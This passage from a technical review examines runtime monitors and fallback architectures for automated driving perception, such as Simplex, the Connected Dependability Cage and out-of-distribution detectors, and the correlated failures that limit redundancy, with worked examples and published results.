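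This is the supervisor that Nolte and colleagues criticise for having no influence on ordinary driving decisions. Building the monitoring into the planner would address that objection, but the car would still need a faster fallback for critical errors. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 28 metres during a two-second tactical decision, more than twice the 12 metres it needs to stop with good brakes. Monitoring in the planner would not help the pedestrian either, because the planner can only work around limitations that the self-representation records.

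*Synergistic Simplex* partly answers the objection by letting the safety layer inform the planner. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes verification. Otherwise, the safety layer overrides the plan. Once the lidar algorithm reports the pedestrian as an obstacle, the learned layer could plan a path around the person instead of stopping the car.

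Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects a safe action, under three assumptions:

- The verification step never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state where a safe action exists, and each such action leads to another state of this kind.
- The safety software is operating within its stated limits.

The proof makes no assumptions about the learned model, so it holds however badly the model performs. But it requires the safety software to be within its limits, which the car must detect or its designers must ensure.

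### The same fault in simulation

Hanselaar and colleagues ran several designs through the same simulated errors at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. Two of the tests involved a missed object, either a pedestrian in the lane or an oncoming vehicle at a junction. The designs differed in what they did with additional perception channels:

- The monitor-actuator design uses a second channel to check the planned path, and brakes if the path is unsafe.
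- The fused design lets the planner use only space that both channels report as free.
- The three-view design checks the plan against three channels and restricts the car's motion if any of them shows a violation.
- The Safety Shell, their own proposal, runs two or three complete driving systems, checks each one's path against every channel's perception, and selects one to drive.

The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision when one or two channels missed the object. The last two columns show how often the car reached its destination when one channel missed the object and when a channel reported a "ghost" pedestrian in an empty lane.

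| Design | Collisions, one channel misses | Collisions, two channels miss | Arrives, one channel misses | Arrives despite ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Monitor-actuator | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fused | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three-view | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

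A second channel prevented every collision when only the first channel made a mistake, but none when both made the same one. The three-channel designs withstood this shared mistake because the researchers left the third channel unaffected. The figures therefore show how an error spreads through each design, not how often real channels would share one. The researchers also gave the checking channels perception as good as the main channel's, which they acknowledge is probably too generous.

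The designs differ most in how much they disrupt the trip. The monitor-actuator car braked at 8 m/s² for the ghost pedestrian, while the fused design planned around it with an average peak deceleration of 0.6 m/s². The Safety Shell also waits before it switches, to give the main channel time to correct itself. In one run, the main channel placed a crossing pedestrian too far from the road. The arbiter kept that channel in control when 1.6 seconds remained for a safe intervention, then switched to the second channel when 1.5 seconds remained. The second channel continued the journey safely.

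### When a computer is lost

Some fail-operational designs address only hardware failures. In *Fail-Operational Automotive Software Design Using Agent-Based Graceful Degradation* (2020), Weiss, Weichslgartner and colleagues consider a car whose control units share the computing work. Giving every safety-critical task a spare computer would be expensive, so their system takes computing resources from non-critical applications when a unit fails.

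A small program called an agent manages each task. The agent for a safety-critical task places an inactive copy of the task on a different control unit and reserves the resources the copy would need, often from a non-critical task on that unit. The units exchange regular heartbeat signals. If the signals from the unit running the safety-critical task stop, the copy starts, the non-critical task shuts down, and the agents look for a place to put a new copy. Because the agents settle the reservations in advance, they don't have to negotiate them immediately after a failure.

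The researchers simulated six control units running 25 applications, about a quarter of them safety-critical, and shut the units down one by one. In most runs, no safety-critical application was lost until the fifth failure. When the system had inactive copies but did not search for new places, it tolerated one failure, and without copies it tolerated none. Safety-critical applications can occupy at most half of the processing capacity if the system is to survive even one failure, since their copies need the other half.

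None of this helps with the missed pedestrian, because the control unit running the perception model keeps sending its heartbeat and so no agent reacts. Even if the unit did fail, its copy would run the same model and miss the same pedestrian.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, combines voting, anomaly detection and a simple fallback in one design. Several learned perception models run side by side, and each produces a list of objects with their classes, positions and orientations. A function monitor compares the lists, but only for objects inside a safe zone around the car. Comparing every object would cause constant alarms, because a lidar usually has a longer range than a camera and many objects are irrelevant to safety. Software calculates the zone from the car's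 speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, so the zone grows as the car speeds up.

Inside the zone, a majority of the models must confirm each object. The monitor compares attributes such as class, distance and size, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. If one model deviates too far, a voter excludes it and the software fuses the others' outputs.

An anomaly monitor uses neural networks to check whether the camera images resemble the training data. If the images don't, the car is meant to switch to a perception path without machine learning. This path clusters lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue under restrictions or stop. Both monitors also record the data for retraining, and a remote control centre can intervene when the car cannot resolve a problem itself.

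The team tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test, they placed a box with a car poster on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping for a box in the road was reasonable, but the monitor had not established which model was right. With only two models there was no majority, so the test could not show the voter excluding one model while the car kept driving.

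In the other test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception model on that recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag, so the system no longer had that safeguard in that scene. The test shows that recording and retraining can work for a scene the model has already encountered, but not that the model would recognise a different person lying in a different place.

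Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and report no rates of missed errors or false alarms. They evaluated each monitor separately and did not validate the automatic switch to the lidar path, the step that would make the design more than an emergency brake.

The layout can miss the ordinary pedestrian. If all the learned models miss the person, their lists agree and the function monitor raises no flag. The anomaly monitor raises none either if the scene resembles the training data. The lidar path might well detect the person, but the car uses it only after an anomaly. *Perception Simplex* runs its lidar algorithm continuously to check the learned model, which handles this error better but may cause more unnecessary stops.

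### Combining designs

The design by Weiss and colleagues handles the loss of a computer, while the others handle wrong outputs, so a car might need both kinds. Schlatow, Möstl and colleagues, in *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2017), warn against designing such mechanisms separately. Functions, software, hardware and security can each have their own self-monitoring, and mechanisms that work sensibly alone can make conflicting decisions. For example, an agent might free a processor by shutting down one of three perception models, leaving the voter without a majority if the other two disagree.

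There is little guidance on how to combine the model, the monitor and the fallback. In *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Architectures for Automated Driving Systems*, Sorokos, Wolf and colleagues (2024) assessed published designs for a Level 3 motorway feature. They found that each design addresses specific problems, often at a different level of abstraction, so the designs are hard to compare and even harder to merge into one architecture.

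A further obstacle is that the designs rest on different assumptions:

| Design | What the monitor must get right | What the fallback must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse channels with voting | Most channels are correct at any moment | The remaining channels can drive throughout the ODD |
| Simplex | The state estimate and the recovery region are accurate | Recover from every state in that region |
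| Perception Simplex | Obstacles and conditions are within the lidar algorithm's proven limits | Stop safely |
| Supervisor channel | Its own perception covers what the nominal channel misses | Reach a minimal risk condition from wherever it takes over |
| Monitoring in the planner | The self-representation records every lost capability | Find at least one safe action among those that remain |
| Agent-based degradation | A failed computer stops sending its heartbeat | Run a correct copy of the task |
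| Connected Dependability Cage | The models disagree or the scene looks unusual | Drive or stop using simple shapes alone |

Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a simple fallback must be acceptable throughout the ODD, and that stopping is not acceptable in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. They prefer several complete driving systems because a situation that is too complex for the main system may also be too complex for a simple fallback. But Törngren and colleagues note that duplicating the main driving system does not solve the problem of showing that it is safe. A more capable fallback can handle situations that a simple one may not, but engineers cannot verify it as they can the simple one.

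## Detecting that the model is outside its competence

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. A missing heartbeat signal reveals a failed computer, but a monitor has to infer a learned model's mistake from the model's input, internal activity or output. Machine-learning researchers have published many detectors that might do this. Most are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but a model can also be wrong about familiar ones.

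### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three classes, which address different questions. In the runway-detection task, the classes work as follows:

| Monitor | Question | What it examines | A reason to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Is the situation outside the ODD? | Measured attributes, such as position | The aircraft is 5° to the side of the runway, and the limit is 4° |
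| OOD monitor | Is the input unlike the training data? | The image alone | The image is brighter than almost every training image |
| Model-scope monitor | Is this model wrong here? | The model's internal activity or output | The activity does not resemble that of past correct detections |

The paper's OOD monitor is deliberately simple. It measures four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and compares them with their range in the training images. If any property falls in the most extreme 1% or so, the monitor rejects the image. An ODD or OOD monitor can run before the model does, while a model-scope monitor can run only after the model has at least partly processed the image.

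This classification departs from common usage. Most detectors published as "OOD detectors" read the model's features or outputs, and an alarm could mean either that the input is strange or that the model has misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues count these detectors as model-scope monitors and argue that engineers should judge them by whether they find the model's errors.

### Model scope and training data

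Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope formally. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the truth, the scope is

*D*_f = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

An ideal monitor would accept every input in *D*_f and reject all others. For object detection, the definition also needs a tolerance, because a predicted box never matches the true outline exactly. Dario and colleagues accept a runway detection if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. They count the whole image as an error if the model misses one runway or reports a false one. A looser tolerance would enlarge the model scope without changing the model.

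The model scope and the training distribution differ in both directions:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input resembles the training data** | Ordinary success | In-distribution error, such as an unaltered photo of a frog that the model misclassifies |
| **Input is unlike the training data** | Generalisation, such as a heavily brightened photo of a cat that the model still recognises | Error on an unfamiliar input |

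A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects every input that differs from the training data (the bottom row), but a car needs a monitor that rejects the model's wrong predictions (the right-hand column). The OOD detector therefore accepts the misclassified frog and rejects the cat, which the model classified correctly.

The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the original photos correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Any cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar brightness would be arbitrary, and the network would still misclassify some images below it and classify some above it correctly. Model scope is unambiguous because an image is in scope if the network classifies it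 correctly, but engineers can check this only on labelled test images.

### How detectors score an input

Most detectors reduce an input to a single number and compare it with a threshold. To see how they work, take an invented network that sorts image patches into pedestrian, vehicle and background. For each class it produces a raw score, or logit. It receives two patches, each with a person in it:

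- Patch A shows a person half hidden by a parked car. The logits are 3 for pedestrian, 1 for vehicle and 2.5 for background, so the network is right but hesitant.
- Patch B shows a person in reflective strips. The logits are 1, 2 and 6, so the network confidently labels the person as background.

A good monitor would accept patch A and reject patch B.

The simplest detector uses the *maximum softmax probability*. The softmax function turns the logits *z*_k into probabilities, and the detector takes the largest one:

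max_k *p*_k, where *p*_k = exp(*z*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum in that formula, log Σ_j exp(*z*_j), and a high value suggests a familiar input. (By convention, the energy itself is the negative of this value.) Unlike softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, the energy score also depends on their overall level. Subtracting 4 from each of patch B's logits would leave the maximum probability at 0.98 but lower the energy score from 6.02 to 2.02. The score can therefore help identify an input for which no class has much support.

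The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features, the internal numbers *e*(*x*) from which it computes the logits. Engineers calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features spread around the means. The detector then measures the squared distance to the nearest class:

min_c (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ term gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Suppose the network has two features, with variances of 1 and 4. The pedestrian mean is (6, 0), the background mean is (0, 0) and the vehicle mean is far away. Patch A, at (3.5, 2), is nearest to the pedestrian mean, with a squared distance of 2.5²/1 + 2²/4 = 7.25. Patch B, at (1, 2), is nearest to the background mean, with a squared distance of 1²/1 + 2²/4 = 2.

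*Box abstraction* records the lowest and highest value of each feature among the training examples of a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects any input that falls outside the box for its predicted class. In the example, the first feature ranges from 4 to 8 for pedestrians and from −2 to 2 for background, while the second ranges from −4 to 4 for both. A few unusual training examples can make a box much larger, so Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out examples that the network misclassifies. Across 54 test scenarios, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

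*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a score. Engineers keep *n* labelled examples out of training and compute *s*_i = 1 − (probability of the true label) for each. They choose an acceptable error rate α and set *q* to the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest *s*_i. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. With 99 examples and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest *s*_i. If *q* is 0.7, the set for patch A contains pedestrian (probability 0.57) and background (0.35). A car could treat a set with two labels as a warning.

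With plausible thresholds, all five detectors get both patches wrong:

| Detector | Accepts if | Patch A (model is right) | Patch B (model is wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | At least 0.9 | 0.57, reject | 0.98, accept |
| Energy score | At least 5 | 3.55, reject | 6.02, accept |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | At most 6 | 7.25, reject | 2, accept |
| Box abstraction | Inside the box | Outside, reject | Inside, accept |
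| Conformal prediction | Only one label | Two labels, reject | One label, accept |

The example is deliberately a worst case. Networks often have low confidence when they are wrong, and these detectors can then catch the error. They fail on patch B because the network maps the person to the middle of the region it associates with background, so nothing computed from its features or logits looks unusual.

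*Ensembles* might help, since a second network could read the same patch differently. If *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, then

*H*(average prediction) = average *H* of the individual predictions + disagreement

Suppose one network gives a 99% probability of a pedestrian and another gives a 99% probability of background. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.92 is disagreement. If both networks give 50% to each, the total is again 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero. *Monte Carlo dropout* is an approximation that needs less computation. It runs one network several times with different units randomly switched off. Networks trained on the same photos may all mistake the person in patch B for background, in which case the disagreement is close to zero.

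An *autoencoder* works independently of the perception model. It compresses an image, rebuilds it as *x̂* and measures the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. However, a small unfamiliar object adds little to the total error. If the average error per pixel is normally 0.01, and the pixels showing a person make up 1% of the image and have an average error of 0.1, the average for the whole image rises only to 0.0109.

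### What a conformal guarantee covers

Unlike the other detectors, conformal prediction guarantees that its prediction set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the network is. This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If engineers calibrate on daytime images and the car drives at night, the true label may be missing from the set with a probability far above α.

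Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all inputs. A model can meet it and still miss every pedestrian of some rare kind, just as a model with a low average miss rate can.

Other guarantees that rely on calibration data have a similar weakness. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that uses data to estimate which true states could have produced a given perception output, and then corrects the output at runtime. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, a car with perfect perception was always safe, but one with learned perception was unsafe in 45. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set that the method had derived from its data, so the guarantee no longer applied.

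### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

If OOD detection were a good substitute for error detection, a flawless OOD detector would catch nearly all of a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues tested this with three image collections. They paired each one with nine sets of OOD images, which gave 27 OOD datasets:

- three sets with classes that the model did not know
- three sets of ordinary test images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation
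- three sets with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

They ran DenseNet and ResNet networks on every dataset. Because they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a detector that never confused the two sources.

This detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors on unknown classes, which should be the easiest case because any answer the model gives for them is wrong. It caught a smaller share on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

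The 93% probably flatters OOD detection, because these tests contain so many unfamiliar images. Let π be the share of inputs from unknown classes, and *e* the model's error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect detector of unknown classes then catches this share of all errors:

π / (π + (1 − π)*e*)

The network's error rate on the original CIFAR-10 photos is *e* = 6.3%. At that rate, the detector catches 94% of errors if half the inputs are from unknown classes, but only 14% if one input in a hundred is. A car that mostly drives in familiar surroundings is closer to the second case.

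OOD tests can also mislead a team choosing between monitors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the ranking for detecting OOD images differed from the ranking for detecting errors. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images.

### Do uncertainty and distance measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the usual detectors are unsuited even to finding OOD inputs. A feature distance shows whether the network represents an input unusually, and an uncertainty score shows how unsure the network is about which of its known labels applies. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

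In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave the two almost the same features. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen target, here a dog, a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

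Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** They trained a classifier on both ordinary and OOD features, which a real monitor could not do, to estimate the best possible result for any feature-based detector. On a difficult test, this classifier still had an error of more than 5% (an AUROC below 0.95), even with features from the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data. Practical detectors did considerably worse than this ideal.
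- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most unknown classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **An extra "unknown" class.** They taught a network to tell keyboards from porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.
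- **Ensembles and similar methods.** Disagreement shrinks as the amount of training data grows, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- **Generative models.** These estimate how probable an input is under the training data, but a better model of the data can be a worse detector. If ordinary values cluster around 0 and OOD values around 2, the accurate model treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks the values better.

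A car's monitor has to find errors, so it may not matter whether it can recognise OOD inputs. This objection answers some of the evidence above. For example, Li and colleagues show that networks are unusually uncertain about ordinary photos that contain several objects. Flagging these photos would be a false alarm for an OOD detector, but the uncertainty may be a useful warning for an error monitor, because the network could easily pick the wrong object.

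The critique remains strong for silent failures, because the reply does not help when the network is confidently wrong. If dogs are an unknown class and the network confidently labels one as a cat, the image is both an OOD input and an error, and the detector misses it either way. Li and colleagues set the threshold of several uncertainty-based detectors to accept 95% of ordinary images. Across 14 networks, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. The network's label must be wrong for any of those images that show an unknown class.

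Li and colleagues point out that when changes are mild, such as noise in an image, it is often better for a model to cope with them than for a monitor to raise an alarm. Outlier exposure works against this goal because it improves the detector partly by shrinking the model scope.

### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to learn from familiar examples alone, since nobody can collect every kind of input that might turn up. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They counted detection as learnable only if a method's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as its training data grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

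If those combinations include every possible one, no method can succeed, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap and the training data does not show where. Fang and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, no method succeeds even when the two kinds of input never overlap. But they found that detection can succeed under other conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to the AUROC metric and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

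Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection possible, because a finite set of examples always fits infinitely many combinations of distributions. But if all unfamiliar inputs are more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none is that close, and its false alarms fall towards zero as the training examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also possible if the distributions are sufficiently smooth. In both cases, engineers can know in advance how many examples they need if the familiar region has a limited size.

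Road scenes probably do not contain such a gap. Between plain black clothing and clothing with strips at every joint, there are jackets with one strip, two strips or a faded strip. The theorems also concern only unfamiliar inputs, so even a detector that met all the conditions would miss errors on familiar ones. Finally, the theorems assume that the detector learns without examples of what it should reject, but engineers can collect examples of errors by running the model on labelled images and recording where it fails.

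### Training a monitor on the model's mistakes

Several recent monitors learn from recorded failures. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) ran two camera-based object detectors on labelled driving images that the detectors had not trained on, and marked every image in which a detector missed an object. It then trained a small network to predict those marks from the detector's internal activity. The images came from two datasets, KITTI and the larger and more varied BDD100K.

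*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) did the same for a lidar detector. Its monitor reads a short sequence of frames, because a growing obstruction may be an early sign of a miss. It covers only objects in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) studies two other tasks. In the first, a model maps lanes, and an error is a lane map that is off by more than 0.5 metres on average. In the second, a model plans the car's path, and an error is a path that deviates from the recorded one by more than 2 metres on average.

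The table gives AUROC for finding the model's errors. Where there are two figures, they are for the two object detectors.

| Task | Best monitor trained on errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects, camera, KITTI (Keser and Knoll) | 0.84 and 0.91 | 0.74 and 0.85, trained on confidence scores alone |
| Missed objects, camera, BDD100K (Keser and Knoll) | 0.72 and 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.80, trained on confidence scores alone |
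| Missed objects, lidar (Yatbaz and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.44, the detector's own confidence |
| Lane mapping (Advani and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.73, novelty of internal activity |
| Path planning (Advani and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.87, trained on internal activity alone |

These monitors do find a real signal, but in the lidar result it is far from a dependable trigger. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues raises false alarms on 75.9% of the good frames. In their test data, about 15 frames in 100 contained a miss. The monitor would catch all but one of these (its safety gain) and reject about 64 good frames (its availability cost). The car could then trust the detector in only about 21 frames out of 100, and roughly one in 28 of those would still contain a miss. Catching only 50% of the frames with a miss would reduce false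 alarms to 24% of good frames.

The detector's own confidence is worse than chance in this test. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the detector finds with high confidence. A missed pedestrian may also produce no detection, so there is no confidence score to inspect.

A monitor that checks a camera-based object detector can look better than it is if a table reports only the errors it missed. On BDD100K, one of Keser and Knoll's monitors missed 3% of the images with an error, but its AUROC of 0.72 implies that it also rejected at least 26% of the images without one. Gaps in the labels may have caused some of its apparent false alarms. In one KITTI image, the object detector correctly found distant vehicles that the human annotators had not marked.

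Errors are easier to predict in lane mapping and planning, possibly because a badly drawn lane or an odd path leaves evidence in the output, while a missed pedestrian may not. Advani and colleagues found that the best lane monitor used only the model's output, such as the length, curvature and confidence of each lane. The best planning monitor used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the model's internal activity brought no statistically clear improvement in either task. Even after the lane monitor had rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23% of the remaining frames contained an error.

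All these monitors learn from recorded failures, so new conditions are the hardest test. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests a monitor in new conditions, although it uses everyday photos instead of driving scenes. The monitor compares the internal features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two diverge. On familiar kinds of photo, it reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for three standard OOD detectors, which had no labelled errors to learn from. The person detector found 64.3% of the people in the photos without a monitor, and 84.5% of those in the photos that the monitor accepted.

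The researchers then kept the same threshold and switched to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The share of people found in accepted images rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results support that figure only for familiar ones. In bad weather, the change most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches and handmade objects, the best standard OOD detector did better than the trained monitor, probably because these images are so unusual that unfamiliarity predicts failure. A vehicle could therefore use both, with the trained monitor catching errors like those already recorded and the OOD detector covering conditions where no errors have been recorded yet.

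## Measuring a monitor and finding the failures it shares with the model

An AUROC shows how well a monitor ranks inputs, but an engineer who has to decide whether to deploy it needs other numbers. How many of the model's errors would remain, and how many correct outputs would the car lose? Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that answer this. In their simplest form, each is a share of all cases:

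| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is wrong** | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| **Model is right** | Availability cost | Normal operation |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. The share of errors the monitor catches is the safety gain divided by that error rate.

The original definitions are broader and compare how safe the whole system is, and how much of its mission it completes, with and without the monitor. This matters when a false rejection is itself dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsuitable landing zones for a drone that has lost its position and must find somewhere to land. If the monitor rejects the only good zone, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored every candidate zone separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the zone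 the drone finally chose.

### A worked result from runway detection

Dario and colleagues used the simple form to test their ODD, OOD and model-scope monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the detector had seen in training. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
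|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31.1% of the images. The system therefore accepted only 59.2% of the images, and 10.5 / 59.2 = 17.7% of those were still wrong. The error rate without the monitors was 20.2%, so a pilot relying on the accepted outputs would barely notice the difference.

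The monitors did slightly better than random rejection. They caught 9.7 points of error, while discarding the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have caught about 8.2 (0.408 × 20.2). Most of the advantage came from the model-scope monitor, which caught 4.0 points when random rejection at the same rate would have caught 2.1. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two meant rejecting another 13% of the images and did not lower the error rate among those that remained.

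The availability lost to the ODD monitor is partly due to how availability was counted, because the detector was never claimed to work outside the approach cone. Better components would probably improve the other figures, since the detector was the smallest version of a standard model and the monitors were deliberately simple. The required overlap of 70% was also stricter than the usual 50%. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

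### When one disturbance defeats both

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to every pixel, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The model-scope monitor rejected only 6% of the images the detector got wrong (4.7% of all images), but about 46% of those it got right (8.5% of all images). Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more errors, equal to 10.8% of all images.

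A likely reason is that this monitor examines the features of each runway the detector finds. If noise stops the detector from finding any runways, the monitor has nothing to examine and raises no alarm, so the same noise makes both fail.

The OOD monitor let no errors through under the same noise, but only because it rejected every image. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a network under such a monitor is safe but performs badly. Rejecting every image is sensible in heavy noise if the aircraft has another way to land, but it does not show that the monitor can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

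Medium-strength frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, was harder. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images. Together, the OOD and model-scope monitors rejected wrong outputs on 11.2% of the images and correct outputs on 21.4%. The error rate among the images they accepted was 40.8%, slightly higher than with no monitor.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables two components meant to protect each other. Engineers who overlook this possibility multiply the components' small failure probabilities and get a very small probability that both fail, but this calculation is valid only if the components fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs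 from the same specification and the programs vote on each output.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

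Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 tests on which two or more programs failed, including two on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 of the 1,000,000 tests, and one from California failed 936. If those two had failed independently, both would have failed on about two of the same tests (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they both failed on 325.

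The programmers had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged through earlier use. They limited their conclusion to this one application and claimed only that redundancy may help less than the calculation predicts.

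In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 tests with joint failures, against 115 expected. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 tests. The worst group of three failed 419 tests, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

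### Correlated errors in neural networks

Learned models have more in common than those students did, since they often share training data, labels and network designs. Even networks that use different sensors often miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera network and a lidar network over 187,544 labelled objects from a public driving dataset. The camera network missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar network missed 39.8%. If their errors were independent, about 21% of the objects would have gone undetected by both, but 31.2% did.

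If a car used the lidar network to check the camera network, the check would fail on 58% of the objects that the camera network missed. The lidar network's overall miss rate is lower, at 40%. Distance explains part of the difference, because far-off objects are hard for both sensors and the dataset contains many of them. But even within 10 metres, the two networks missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. The exact numbers would change with a different pair of networks.

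Faults between the sensors and the networks can also affect the model and its monitor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that methods for combining sensor data often assume that sensors degrade independently, while software faults such as frozen or delayed frames corrupt the data before it is combined.

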